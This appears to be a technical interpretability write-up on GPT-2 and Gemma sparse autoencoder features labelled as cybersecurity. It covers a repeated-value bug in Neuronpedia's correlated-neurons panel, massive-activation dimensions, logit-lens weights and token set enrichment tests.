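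### The repeated column

The correlated neurons panel has a more basic problem, the repeated alignment values already noted on feature 106's page. Feature 5569 and two more security features show the same repetition:

| Feature | Alignment: dimension and value | Correlated neurons: dimension, printed Pearson, cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 106 (layer 8) | 723: 0.12<br>35: 0.10<br>701: 0.09 | 288: 0.12, 0.09<br>326: 0.10, 0.07<br>723: 0.09, 0.06 |
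| 5569 (layer 8) | 480: 0.38<br>447: 0.21<br>288: 0.14 | 288: 0.38, 0.09<br>575: 0.21, 0.07<br>480: 0.14, 0.01 |
| 2260 (layer 8) | 447: 0.15<br>737: 0.11<br>181: 0.10 | 288: 0.15, 0.07<br>575: 0.11, 0.06<br>737: 0.10, 0.05 |
| 35126 (layer 6) | 739: 0.07<br>150: 0.05<br>481: 0.05 | 288: 0.07, 0.28<br>195: 0.05, 0.01<br>651: 0.05, 0.13 |

Feature 2260, which Neuronpedia labels "topics related to cyber attacks, hacking, computer systems, and data breaches", is from the same dictionary as feature 5569. Feature 35126 is from a dictionary by a team at Apollo Research, so the fault isn't specific to Bloom's SAEs. The three pages mentioned earlier bring the total to seven pages and 21 values, with no exceptions.

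The values are copied row by row, so a printed "correlation" is not even the alignment of the dimension next to it. For example, feature 5569 has an alignment of 0.38 with dimension 480, but the correlation column lists 0.14 for that dimension because it is in the third row.

The alignment panel has the original values, and the correlation column is wrong. Dividing feature 5569's alignment values by their shares of L1 gives an L1 norm of about 20 in all three rows, as it should if the values are coordinates of one direction.

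The rest of the correlation panel is probably usable. The cosine similarities don't duplicate any other values. On Neuronpedia's page for feature 35126 they run 0.28, 0.01, 0.13, so the panel doesn't sort by cosine. It most likely sorts by the real Pearson correlation and then prints the wrong numbers for it. If so, the listed dimensions are the most correlated ones.

The cause is less clear. The *SAEDashboard* documentation lists correlations among the statistics it displays but doesn't explain the repetition. The error could come from the software that produces the data or from the website that displays it. Anyone who needs the real correlations can compute them from the SAE and a sample of OpenWebText, which are both public.

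### Dimensions 447 and 288

Dimension 447 is among the top alignments of features 5569 and 2260, and dimension 288 tops the correlation list of all four features in the table. There is good evidence that 447, at least, is not a security dimension, although a reader could easily assume that both are.

The post *the curious case of the bos token* finds that dimension 447 has the largest activation in GPT-2 small, about 3,000 at the first position of a text. Values at later positions are typically a hundred times smaller. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the general pattern. A *massive activation* is a single value above 100 and roughly a thousand or more times the median, and it occurs in the same few dimensions whatever the input. In GPT-2, massive activations appear only on the starting token.

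Their function involves attention, the mechanism by which a token draws information from earlier tokens. Many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is, perhaps because this lets them do almost nothing when their output isn't useful. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) measured the effect in layers 4 to 11 of GPT-2 small, where tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position 56% of their attention on average. Disabling the connections through which attention reads three massive dimensions reduced this to 37%, while disabling three random dimensions changed nothing. The post on GPT-2's first token likewise found that increasing dimension 447 at that token drew more attention to it in 99.9% of the heads and positions checked from layer 4 onwards.

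So dimension 447 helps the model direct attention and has no particular connection with hacking. Its large values also explain why it is missing from the correlation lists. If the sample includes the first token of each 128-token passage, a value of 3,000 on one token in 128 gives the dimension a standard deviation of about 260. This makes σ<sub>j</sub> in the formula above so large that the dimension's correlation with almost any feature is close to zero, whatever their alignment.

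It is harder to say why two security features write to dimension 447 at all. The post shows that the model's weights also push up 447 at ordinary positions, so many features might have a component there. SAE training could also contribute, because it minimises squared distance and a few dimensions dominate distances at this layer. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, compared the vectors of random tokens at the point in GPT-2 where Bloom's layer 8 SAEs take their input. After they removed the three dimensions with the highest variance, the remaining 765 explained less than 1% of the variation in distance between tokens.

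Cosine similarity is less extreme, but three dimensions still accounted for 67% of the average similarity between random tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel call these *rogue dimensions* and recommend standardising every dimension before comparing vectors, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Pearson correlation does this automatically, which is another reason the missing column would have been useful.

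Researchers disagree about how much these dimensions matter to a model's output, though they tested different things. Sun, Chen and colleagues set four massive activations to zero in an early layer of LLaMA2-7B and its performance collapsed, while fixing them at their average values did no harm. *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* reports that zeroing GPT-2 small's outlier dimensions also has a large effect on its loss. But Timkey and van Schijndel found that zeroing the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity in GPT-2's final layer hardly changed the model's predictions. Perhaps the large values matter while attention heads are still using them, and much less afterwards. Outliers in the final layer may also serve a different function, since Macocco, Graichen and colleagues trace last-layer outlier dimensions in several modern models to a tendency to predict frequent words, in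 *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*.

#### Is 288 an outlier too?

None of this work identifies dimension 288 as an outlier, so the cosine similarities are the only evidence. A dimension can have a noticeable cosine similarity with a feature without being related to it. For example, if dimension 288 had the same positive value on every token, its Pearson correlation with anything would be zero or undefined, but its cosine similarity with a feature of density *p* could be as high as √*p*.

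| Feature | Density | Highest cosine possible with a constant dimension | Cosine with dimension 288 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | 0.900% | 0.095 | 0.09 |
| 2260 | 0.361% | 0.060 | 0.07 |
| 5569 | 0.455% | 0.067 | 0.09 |
| 35126 | 9.889% | 0.314 | 0.28 |

A constant dimension could account for the whole cosine similarity for features 106 and 35126, but not for features 2260 and 5569. Dimension 288 must therefore have somewhat larger values than usual on the tokens where those last two features fire. For feature 5569, the typical size would have to be at least a quarter above normal.

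My best reading of these numbers is that dimension 288 varies with all four features and isn't merely constant, but this would be wrong if the sort order is not by Pearson correlation.

All four features have security-related labels, so dimension 288 could carry some information about technical text. It could equally be a general-purpose dimension that correlates with many kinds of feature. For a fifth feature, from Bloom's 24,576-feature dictionary, Neuronpedia lists dimensions 511, 701 and 255 but not 288, though one exception isn't enough to decide between these explanations. A better test would be to check how often 288 ranks first for features unrelated to security.

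### How many neurons a feature usually involves

Feature 106's lack of a preferred dimension is probably not unusual. Nanda's 2023 replication suggests that features spread over many neurons are normal, even when the SAE works on real neurons.

Nanda trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the 2,048 neurons of a one-layer model. He expected many features to depend on a few neurons, partly because only a few neurons fire on any given input, which should make single neurons and small groups of them useful for an SAE to learn. To check, he calculated how much of the squared length of each feature's decoder direction lay on the top neuron and on the next nine, leaving out the ultra-low-frequency features.

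| Group | Criterion | Share of features |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | Top neuron above 35%, next nine below 10% | 3.9% |
| Up to about ten neurons | Neither of the other groups | 4.0% |
| Dense | Top ten together below 35% | 92.1% |

By this measure, feature 106's top dimension accounts for 1.4% of its squared length, and feature 5569's accounts for 14%. A coordinate would have to reach 0.59 to pass the 35% threshold, so even feature 5569 is far from a one-neuron feature. The comparison is only approximate because those two features come from a residual stream.

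A feature can count as dense and still be much more concentrated on a few neurons than a random direction is. In a random direction over 2,048 neurons, the top ten would have only about 5% of the squared length. Nanda also measured *kurtosis*, which is high when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. On his scale, random directions score about zero, and a direction that lies entirely on one of 2,048 neurons would score about 2,040. Almost all his features scored higher than the random ones, and a few reached 1,700. Most features in his SAE therefore weighted some neurons more heavily than others without depending on any one of them.

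The 92% may be misleading because Nanda couldn't rule out that the SAE adds noise to directions that are really much sparser. A bug also let the lengths of the decoder directions drift from one. This doesn't directly affect the shares, which are ratios, but he warns that it may have influenced his results through training. He didn't study whether features that rely on fewer neurons are easier to interpret. Six of the first eight features he looked at seemed interpretable, and he reports that some fairly dense features were interpretable.

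High alignment with a real neuron makes a feature easier to study. One of Nanda's features, which responds to headlines and title case, gets most of its direction from a single neuron, so studying that neuron should explain much of what the feature contributes. The neuron may still respond to more than headlines, because other features can write to it. Even the neuron nearest to the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to other languages as well. The feature and the neuron may also fire on different tokens, because the alignment panel ignores the encoder direction.

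High alignment doesn't guarantee an effect on the model's output, either. In Nanda's model, 2,048 neurons write to a residual stream of 512 dimensions, so three-quarters of the dimensions of neuron space have no effect downstream. He found that a significant part of each feature's direction lay in that ineffective space, and suggested training SAEs on what the neurons write to the stream instead. An SAE trained on the residual stream itself, like feature 106's, avoids this problem. But its alignment panel lists residual stream dimensions, such as 447, where a high value may reflect how the model manages attention rather than what the feature means.

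## Which next tokens the cybersecurity feature raises and lowers

Feature 106's decoder direction looks random relative to the 768 axes of the residual stream, but its effects on GPT-2's vocabulary appear to follow a pattern. The tokens it raises most are ␣hackers and ␣hacker. The tokens it lowers most, zl and ␣Presbyter, have no obvious connection with hacking or each other.

### From decoder direction to logit weight

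The layers of a transformer only add to the residual stream, so a vector in the stream before layer 8 is still part of the sum after layer 11. In the SAE's decomposition, when feature 106 has activation *f*, one part of that sum is *f***d**, and **r** is everything else in the final stream.

The model doesn't multiply **r** + *f***d** by the unembedding straight away. It first applies a *layer normalisation*, the rescaling step mentioned in earlier sections. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write it as subtracting the average of the coordinates and dividing by their standard deviation, σ. GPT-2 then multiplies each dimension by a learned number and adds a learned bias. All of this except the division by σ is the same for every input, so it can go into an adjusted unembedding and a constant. With **u**<sub>v</sub> for token *v*'s row of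 the adjusted unembedding and *b*<sub>v</sub> for the constant, the token's logit is:

$$\text{logit}_v=\frac{\mathbf{u}_v\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\sigma}+\frac{f}{\sigma}\,(\mathbf{u}_v\cdot\mathbf{d})+b_v$$

The middle term is the feature's direct effect on the token. The logit weight is the dot product **u**<sub>v</sub>·**d**. Since **d** has length one, the weight equals the length of the token's row times the cosine of the angle between the row and **d**. For example, a row of length 4 at a cosine of 0.25 gives a weight of 1. Tokens with long rows therefore get large positive or negative weights more easily than tokens with short rows.

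The weight leaves out σ, which varies by token position and can't be known without running the model. Some papers, including *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), handle this by applying the normalisation to the decoder direction itself. The coordinates of a unit vector in 768 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 1/√768, so this multiplies every weight by roughly 28. The weight of ␣hackers would then be about 28 instead of 1.01. The order of the tokens stays the same, but weights from two publications may not be comparable.

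Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, also normalise each feature separately and acknowledge that this is an approximation, because the real σ depends on everything else in the stream. To check whether normalising changes how features rank, they compared normalised and unnormalised scores in 128 attention heads of Google's Gemma-2-9B. The average rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.99, depending on the layer. These were attention scores, so the result may not carry over to logits.

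#### What the direct path leaves out

Reading an intermediate vector through the unembedding is called the *logit lens*. The blogger nostalgebraist proposed it in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, as a "simple (if partial)" way to see what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. Feature pages apply it to a single decoder direction instead of the whole activation vectors used in that post.

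For feature 106, the lens skips four layers. Their response to the feature could add to its direct effect, cancel it or affect different tokens altogether. Liu and Deng identified features whose decoder directions strongly influence the next layer's attention patterns. By their criterion, these made up 54% of features in Gemma-2-9B and 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. Such a feature's top tokens could leave out much of what it does.

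Other lenses are meant to account for the skipped layers by using a map, learned from a body of text, that carries an intermediate vector to the final layer. The choice of text affects the result. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted one such lens, the Jacobian lens, on English text and again on Chinese text. At one layer of the model Ministral-3-8B, the two versions gave different top tokens for the same vectors on every prompt. Two versions fitted on text in the same language differed on at most 10% of prompts. The plain logit lens involves no fitting, so anyone with the weights will get the same list for feature 106.

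Liu and Deng used ablation to test how well such a list predicts what happens when the whole model runs, looking at features whose top tokens formed a coherent group. They took the text on which each feature fires most strongly, set the feature to zero, and measured how far the logit of its top token moved. For comparison, they removed another feature that fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length but no coherent top tokens. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the coherent features, depending on the model and layer, and at most 0.13 for the others. At layers 25 and 30 of Gemma-2-9B, which are at about the same relative depth as feature 106, the median for coherent features was 1.2 and 2.1 respectively.

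This is decent evidence that the feature affects the top token. It's weaker than the ratio makes it look, because the comparison feature had no particular reason to affect that token. The researchers also recorded the size of the change but not its sign, so the test doesn't confirm that the token's logit falls when the feature is removed. They used each feature's strongest example, so the test provides little evidence about typical firings.

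### The positive list

Feature 106's ten most raised tokens, with the weights that Neuronpedia gives, fall into three groups:

| Group | Tokens and weights |
|---|---|
| Whole words and abbreviations about security | ␣hackers 1.01, ␣hacker 1.00, CVE 0.97, ␣vulnerabilities 0.86, ␣hacking 0.84, ␣breach 0.84 |
| Word endings that fit the subject | ware 0.89, ionage 0.88, WARE 0.86 |
| Word ending with a doubtful connection | intosh 0.93 |

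CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw an identifier such as CVE-2014-0160. The CVE token has no space in front, so it would typically come after a bracket or at the start of a line.

The list includes word endings because GPT-2's tokeniser splits any word that doesn't have its own token. Salamone's *gpt2 tokenization* gives the example of "chartreuse", which becomes "chart", "re" and "use". The tokeniser uses *byte-pair encoding*, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges a common adjacent pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches its planned size, which Hugging Face's configuration for GPT-2 gives as 50,257.

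Shorter tokens stay in the vocabulary even after a merge makes them nearly redundant. A commenter on the post *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens* explains that the procedure has to create ␣behavi on the way to ␣behavior, and then almost always uses the longer token. The token ionage probably came about in the same way, since "espionage" is about the only common English word that ends with those letters. If the vocabulary also has a token for the whole word, ionage will only come up in unusual spellings, and raising its logit will rarely matter.

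"Ware" is a more useful ending, since it completes "malware", "ransomware" and "spyware" whenever the tokeniser splits them. It also completes "software" and "hardware", so it supports a label about computing as much as one about hacking. "Ware" and "WARE" are separate tokens with their own rows in the unembedding, and both are near the top, which suggests the direction relates to the word and not just to one token's row.

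A word ending can only come next if the word has already begun. If feature 106 fires on "the", then "ware" gets the same boost as it would after "ransom", but it is so unlikely there that the boost makes no practical difference. The list shows which tokens the feature boosts, but not whether any of them are plausible where it fires.

The list also can't separate the meanings of a word. He et al. point out that every sense of "bug" shares one row of the unembedding. Their method breaks the rows into shared components, and on a prompt about a programmer filing a report, the components that favoured "bug" over "insect" were mostly about software defects. Similarly, the weight of 0.84 for ␣breach covers breaches of databases, contracts and castle walls. We read it as a data breach only because of the other tokens near it in the list.

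GPT-2 has tied embeddings, meaning it uses the same embedding row to read a token in and to predict it. This makes ␣hackers and ␣hacker harder to interpret too. They may be at the top of the list because feature 106 makes them more likely to come next, or because it fires on them and its direction still resembles their embeddings. Arad and colleagues found that the second pattern is common in the first half of Gemma 2's layers, so the list alone isn't enough to rule it out here.

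#### Where "intosh" comes from

The token "intosh" may not be a computing term here, even though it completes "Macintosh". Another Neuronpedia page covers feature 34392, from Apollo Research's dictionary for layer 6, which is labeled "phrases related to cybersecurity and hacking activities". Its most raised token is also intosh, at 1.23, but the next ones are athon, nik, sonian and aday, which look like the ends of words such as "marathon", "Smithsonian" and "Faraday". In that list, intosh seems to be another word ending rather than a reference to computers.

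The two pages also share ikk and ŃĶ among their most lowered tokens. If both features' lists were random, we would expect two top-ten lists to have only 0.002 tokens in common:

$$10\times\frac{10}{50{,}257}\approx 0.002$$

One shared token at the top and two at the bottom are far too many to be chance. These tokens may have unusually long rows, which would put them at one end or the other for many features. Or the two decoder directions may share a component, perhaps because both features respond to similar text. The token intosh isn't at the top for every feature, though, since feature 5569's positive list doesn't contain it. Counting how often the three tokens appear on the pages of unrelated features would show which explanation is right. Until someone does that, it's safer not to use intosh as evidence for the label.

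### How much a logit weight changes the odds

To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities therefore depends only on the difference between their logits. When feature 106 fires, its direct effect multiplies the ratio between tokens A and B by:

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{f\,(w_A-w_B)}{\sigma}\right)$$

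The feature's contribution to each logit is proportional to its activation, so its effect on the odds is exponential. An activation five times as strong raises the odds multiplier to the fifth power.

The table gives this multiplier for ␣hackers relative to three other tokens. The activations of 2 and 10 are only examples, as is the σ of 10 in the last two columns, because Neuronpedia doesn't publish σ or the activations of feature 106. The other columns leave out the normalisation, as the feature page does.

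| ␣hackers compared with | Difference in weight | *f* = 2, no rescaling | *f* = 10, no rescaling | *f* = 2, σ = 10 | *f* = 10, σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a token of weight 0 | 1.01 | 7.5 | 24,000 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| ␣breach | 0.17 | 1.4 | 5.5 | 1.03 | 1.2 |
| zl | 1.72 | 31 | 30 million | 1.4 | 5.6 |

The normalisation greatly changes the size of the effect. An activation of 10 makes ␣hackers either 24,000 times or almost three times as likely relative to a neutral token, depending on σ, which the page leaves out. The weights can be used to rank tokens, but not to estimate effect sizes unless σ is known.

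Even a large multiplier may have little effect on the text. If ␣hackers starts with a probability of one in 100,000, multiplying its odds by 2.7 still leaves it very unlikely. The exponential is another reason to expect weak firings to matter less than strong ones. In the example with σ = 10, an activation of 2 raises the odds of ␣hackers by about 22%, while an activation of 10 raises them by 175%.

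Strictly speaking, the growth isn't quite exponential, because the feature's own contribution makes σ larger. If **d** is perpendicular to the rest of the stream and σ<sub>0</sub> is the standard deviation without the feature, then approximately:

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\sigma_0^2+\frac{f^2}{768}}$$

With σ<sub>0</sub> = 10, an activation of 10 changes σ by less than 0.1%. Increasing σ by a factor of √2 would require an activation of 277. The change in σ matters mainly for steering, where researchers may set activations far above those in ordinary text.

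Some parts of a model act mainly through the normalisation, as dense nullspace features do. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in the last layer of GPT2-medium whose weights have the 15th largest norm in the model, but which has less direct effect across the vocabulary than any other neuron. When they fixed its activation at higher values, σ rose sharply. This squeezed the logits together and made the model less certain, but hardly changed the ranking of the tokens.

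### Why every feature has a top ten

A page for a random direction would also show ten tokens that seem to stand out, because the software sorts all 50,257 logit weights and prints the highest and lowest. If those weights followed a bell curve, the largest would be about 4.2 standard deviations above the average and the tenth largest about 3.6.

Feature 106's published weights match a bell curve with an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.21, values chosen to fit the weights. The right-hand column below comes from this curve.

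| Position | Feature 106 | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Most raised | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Tenth most raised | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Tenth most lowered | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| Most lowered | −0.71 | −0.79 |

So weights as large as 1.01 are not remarkable in themselves. The fit uses only two points, so it doesn't prove that the rest of the weights follow a bell curve, and the right tail may be longer than a bell curve's.

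The evidence is which tokens appear in feature 106's list. Suppose 200 tokens in the vocabulary are about computer security. Ten tokens drawn at random would include 0.04 of them on average, but feature 106's list has at least six. If the tokens were independent, the chance of getting six or more would be well under one in a billion.

The tokens in the list aren't independent evidence, because tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar rows. Any direction close to the row for ␣hacker will also be close to those for ␣hackers and ␣hacking, so the three together are little more evidence than one. CVE, ␣vulnerabilities and ␣breach look less alike, but they also occur in the same kinds of text. A random direction could in principle be close to a cluster like this one and produce a list with a theme.

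The agreement with the label makes that unlikely here, because the label doesn't depend on the logit weights. A random direction might well have some theme, but that theme would also have to match the label. Finding a theme only after reading the list would be much weaker evidence, because it is much easier to do.

Feature 106 also has a label and top tokens that are easier to read than is typical. Liu and Deng counted a feature's token list as coherent if its top ten tokens were spelled alike and had similar embeddings, and a few tokens dominated the top 100. On average across layers, 24% of features met all three criteria in Gemma-2-2B, 26% in Gemma-2-9B and 21% in Llama-3.1-8B. A language model that saw only the top five tokens gave mostly the same classifications.

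These percentages depend on the choice of cut-offs, which have no natural place because the scores vary continuously. Liu and Deng used the median scores of one layer about two-thirds of the way through each model. With looser cut-offs, half the features in Gemma-2-9B passed, and with stricter ones a tenth did. Their spelling test also gives higher scores to lists of variants of one word than to lists about a subject, so a list containing both CVE and ␣breach would score lower than it should.

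### The shape of the whole distribution

Ten tokens from each end are 0.04% of the vocabulary. Bloom and Lin, in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, looked at all the weights instead. They studied Bloom's larger dictionary for the same layer of GPT-2 small and described each feature by three statistics: the standard deviation *s*, the *skewness* and the *kurtosis*. With *N* tokens and an average weight of *w̄*, the last two are:

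$$\text{skewness}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_v\left(\frac{w_v-\bar w}{s}\right)^3\qquad\text{kurtosis}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_v\left(\frac{w_v-\bar w}{s}\right)^4$$

A bell curve has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Positive skewness means a longer tail among the raised tokens, and high kurtosis means that a few tokens are extremely far from the mean on either side.

The idea came from Gurnee and colleagues' work on neurons. *Prediction neurons* raise the logits of a small group of tokens and leave most others unchanged. One in GPT2-medium raises numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. *Suppression neurons* lower the logits of a small group. *Partition neurons* split the vocabulary in two, for example by raising tokens that begin with a space and lowering those that don't. The logit effects of prediction neurons have high kurtosis and positive skewness, those of suppression neurons have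 high kurtosis and negative skewness, and those of partition neurons have high variance.

Bloom and Lin found similar kinds of SAE feature, plus one more:

| Kind of feature | Distribution of logit weights | Tokens involved |
|---|---|---|
| Local context | High kurtosis, low standard deviation | Closing brackets and quotation marks |
| Prediction | High skewness, moderate standard deviation | Digits, words in capitals, verbs of one form |
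| Partition | High standard deviation, low kurtosis, often two humps | Tokens with or without an initial space or capital |
| Suppression | Negative skewness, low kurtosis | Similar to partition features, but more one-sided |

A feature's top ten tokens can fail to show what it does. The page for feature 4467 doesn't make its role clear, but when Bloom and Lin plotted tokens with and without an initial space separately, the two groups had visibly different weights, with the feature favouring tokens without a space.

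The boundaries between these kinds are loose. Bloom and Lin give no exact thresholds, didn't count the features of each kind, and suspect that suppression features may just be partition features that apply in narrower contexts. A later study of neurons, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025), set its variance threshold to yield 1,000 partition neurons. It then set the kurtosis threshold at 231 above the bell curve's value, high enough that no neuron could belong to both groups. These thresholds work for sorting neurons, but they don't show that the groups are naturally separate.

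Bloom and Lin give prediction features a standard deviation between 0.03 and 0.07, which seems too small for the weights that Neuronpedia shows for this dictionary. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 would end at about ±0.2, but the weights for a feature such as 5569 reach roughly 0.7 or more at both ends. If 0.03 to 0.07 were variances, the standard deviations would be 0.17 to 0.26 and the ends would be at about 0.7 to 1.1, which fits much better. The plot may have used variances, or a different scale for the weights. In either case, the published range isn't directly comparable with the values on a feature page.

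Feature 106 might not stand out by any of the three statistics, even if its label is right. Suppose its weights for 50 security tokens are five standard deviations above the average, and all its other weights follow a bell curve. The skewness would be only 0.1 and the kurtosis about 3.5. The statistics work well for finding features that affect a large class of tokens, such as every verb ending in "-ing", or that affect a few tokens extremely strongly. A feature for a subject like computer security may raise only a few dozen tokens by a moderate amount, which makes its weights hard to distinguish from a bell curve using these statistics.

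### Testing a set of tokens

A better way to test whether a feature relates to a subject is to choose a set of tokens in advance and check where they fall in the ranking. Bloom and Lin do this with *token set enrichment analysis*, which they adapted from a method biologists use to check whether a known group of genes is unusually active in a sample.

The test sorts all tokens by logit weight and goes down the list, keeping a running total that rises at each token in the set and falls at each token outside it. In the simplest version, each rise is 1 divided by the number of tokens in the set and each fall is 1 divided by the number outside it, so the total ends at zero. The enrichment score is the furthest the total gets from zero.

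For example, take a set of 100 security tokens, and suppose 60 of them are among feature 106's 1,000 most raised tokens. After those 1,000 tokens the total is:

$$\frac{60}{100}-\frac{940}{50{,}157}\approx 0.58$$

A set scattered at random through the ranking would usually stay below 0.14. This comparison uses far more of the data than the top ten tokens do, and it would still work if no single token were extreme. Nobody seems to have published such a result for feature 106.

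Bloom and Lin ran the test on the 5,000 features with the highest skewness. Their token sets included the 33,135 tokens that begin with a space, tokens in capitals, four verb forms, and the 300 most common names for American boys and for girls. They then looked more closely at some of the highest scores.

Feature 89 scored highly for tokens in capitals. The full distribution showed that it raises these tokens in general, and it also appeared to improve the model's predictions before longer ones. The test therefore gave a more accurate description of the feature than its top ten tokens, which suggested that it favoured two-letter capitals after a space.

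Feature 5382 had the highest score of any feature for verbs ending in "-ing". The only tokens in the set with low weights were ␣Viking, Ring and String, which the automatic tagger had mistaken for verbs, so their low weights were correct.

Feature 18006 scored highly for both past participles and past-tense verbs. Many English words are both, so the two scores amount to one result. Testing words such as "began" and "begun", where the forms differ, would show whether the feature raises one form more than the other.

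The results for names were the most complicated. Feature 2896 scored highly for boys' names, but the tokens it raises most also include titles such as "Mr", and it often fires on punctuation after "he" or "his". It seems to be about men in general rather than names. Feature 18206 raises girls' names and also fires on them, most strongly on the second half of a name that the tokeniser has split, such as the "ole" in "Carole". Bloom and Lin couldn't tell whether it predicts names or only recognises them because the embeddings are tied, which is the same difficulty as with ␣hacker and feature 106.

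The biggest limitation is that somebody has to think of the right set of tokens first. Bloom and Lin also didn't calculate how high a score could get by chance or correct for running thousands of tests at once, both of which are standard in biology. They present the scores as a way to find features worth a closer look. For feature 106, choosing the security tokens after reading its top ten tokens would also guarantee a good score.

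### The negative list

The tokens that feature 106 lowers most are zl, ␣Presbyter, ␣Kinn, coat, ŃĶ, ␣Towns, alist, ikk, vation and ␣Relative. There's no good reason to believe that these tokens together represent an opposite of hacking. Bloom and Lin write that negative logits are often uninterpretable and that both ends of a feature's list rarely make sense. They mention feature 2896 as a plausible exception, because the tokens it lowers most relate to women.

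This is partly because SAE activations are never negative, so the decoder direction **d** is never subtracted from the reconstruction. Training pushes **d** towards whatever the feature represents, but usually not away from anything in particular. The tokens at the bottom of the ranking are those whose rows happen to point furthest in the opposite direction.

Lowering the tokens on the negative list also makes almost no difference, because several are fragments that are already very unlikely in most contexts. If zl has a probability of one in a million, an activation of 2 reduces it to about a quarter of that, even without rescaling, and the other tokens gain practically nothing. The list would be informative if it contained tokens that are plausible where the feature fires.

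#### A feature that lowers "attacker"

Feature 46027 in Gemma-2-2B has the opposite pattern. Neuronpedia labels it "software security" and lists its density as 0.029%. It belongs to a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the SAE that is trained to predict what the model's layers add to the residual stream, using the stream's contents at an earlier point. This feature reads from layer 1.

| End of the list | Tokens and weights |
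|---|---|
| Most lowered, forms of "attack" | ␣attacker −0.94, ␣attackers −0.84, ␣attacking −0.60, ␣attack −0.58, attacker −0.56, ␣attacked −0.55 |
| Most lowered, other tokens | findpost −0.83, sizeCache −0.66, setVerticalGroup −0.59, ␣kasarigan −0.56 |
| Most raised, from 0.69 down to 0.55 | migrationBuilder, ␣Efq, ␣bower, ␣photolibrary, ␣Huguen, ␣Económica, ␣SEK, ␣Spaghetti, ␣doubtnut, ␣Belg |

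The raised tokens look like the top of a random ranking. Six of the ten lowered tokens are forms of "attack". Their rows are similar, as with the "hack" words, so they are weaker evidence than six unrelated tokens would be, but "attack" also fits the feature's label, which comes from the texts. The feature's direct effect is therefore to make a security word less likely. A reader who looked only at the positive list would see no clear effect, and one who looked only at the label would guess that the feature makes security words more likely.

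One possible explanation is that 46027 is a suppression feature, although it reads from layer 1 of 26 and Gurnee and colleagues found suppression neurons mainly at the very end of the model. They also found that these neurons fire far more often when the next token really is one of those they suppress. They suggest that the neurons fire when a token is plausible but not certain, and keep the model from being too confident about it. If 46027 worked the same way, it would fire in security texts where "attacker" could well come next, and lower the probability of that token.

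The feature could also be removing a word the model has just read. Gemma-2-2B has tied embeddings, so subtracting part of the embedding of ␣attacker from the residual stream lowers that token's logit as a side effect. An early layer might do this to replace the general word, which can also mean a footballer, with something more specific to software. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the first quarter of their models whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights. But those neurons fire very frequently, while feature 46027 fires on about 3 tokens in 10,000, so the parallel is not close.

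The logit lens may also be unreliable this early, with nearly all of the model's layers still to run. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers, each with its own decoder direction, and Neuronpedia lists no configuration for this dictionary that would show which direction the weights come from. But an unreliable lens alone wouldn't pick out six forms of a word that matches the label, so unreliability probably isn't the whole explanation.

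Of these explanations, it seems most likely that the feature removes a word, mainly because of the layer and the tied embeddings. The example texts could show whether this is right. If feature 46027 fires on the word "attacker" itself, it is probably changing how the model represents that word. If it fires on words just before "attacker", such as "an" or "the", suppression becomes more likely, and setting the feature to zero should raise the probability of "attacker" as the next token.

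## Features labelled cybersecurity that do different jobs

Feature 46027 has a software-security label but makes "attacker" less likely, so readers can't tell from a label alone what a feature does to the output. Five features in GPT-2 small show this more clearly. Their Neuronpedia labels all mention hacking or cybersecurity, but the rest of their panels suggest five different jobs.

### The verdict on feature 106

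The best hypothesis is that feature 106 fires most strongly on words about hacking and computer security, then directly raises the logits of other words on the same subject. The label supports the first claim because it comes from the feature's strongest activations, and the positive logits support the second.

The token intosh, which looked doubtful before, probably belongs on the list too, because it completes "Hackintosh", a home-made PC that runs Apple's operating system. It is also among the top tokens of feature 34392, along with athon and aday. Those two are better explained as endings of "hackathon" and "Hackaday", a website for electronics hobbyists, than of "marathon" and "Faraday". If both features respond to the word "hack", that would also explain why their negative lists overlap.

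The hypothesis covers only feature 106's strong firings, because the feature probably fires too often for hacking-related words to account for most of its firings. Neuron alignment, correlated neurons and the negative logits add nothing to this reading. The histogram and example texts could show what the weak firings are, but copies of the page lack them.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, treats any feature description as a hypothesis to test on new examples, including hard negatives that nearly fit. It also separates three easily confused claims: that a feature predicts a property of the text, that it is useful for steering the model towards that property, and that the model relies on it to produce its output. Feature 106's page provides evidence for the first claim, weak evidence for the second and none for the third.

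Visitors to Neuronpedia can enter their own text, so hard negatives for feature 106 are easy to try:

| Text | Result that would count against the hypothesis | Better description in that case |
|---|---|---|
| A gardener hacks at a hedge | Fires as strongly as on computer hacking | The word "hack" in any sense |
| A review of accounting software | Fires as strongly as on hacking | Computing in general |
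| A burglary or a spy story without computers | Fires as strongly as on hacking | Intrusion or espionage |
| A security notice about a memory bug, without the word "hack" | Doesn't fire | Hacking only |

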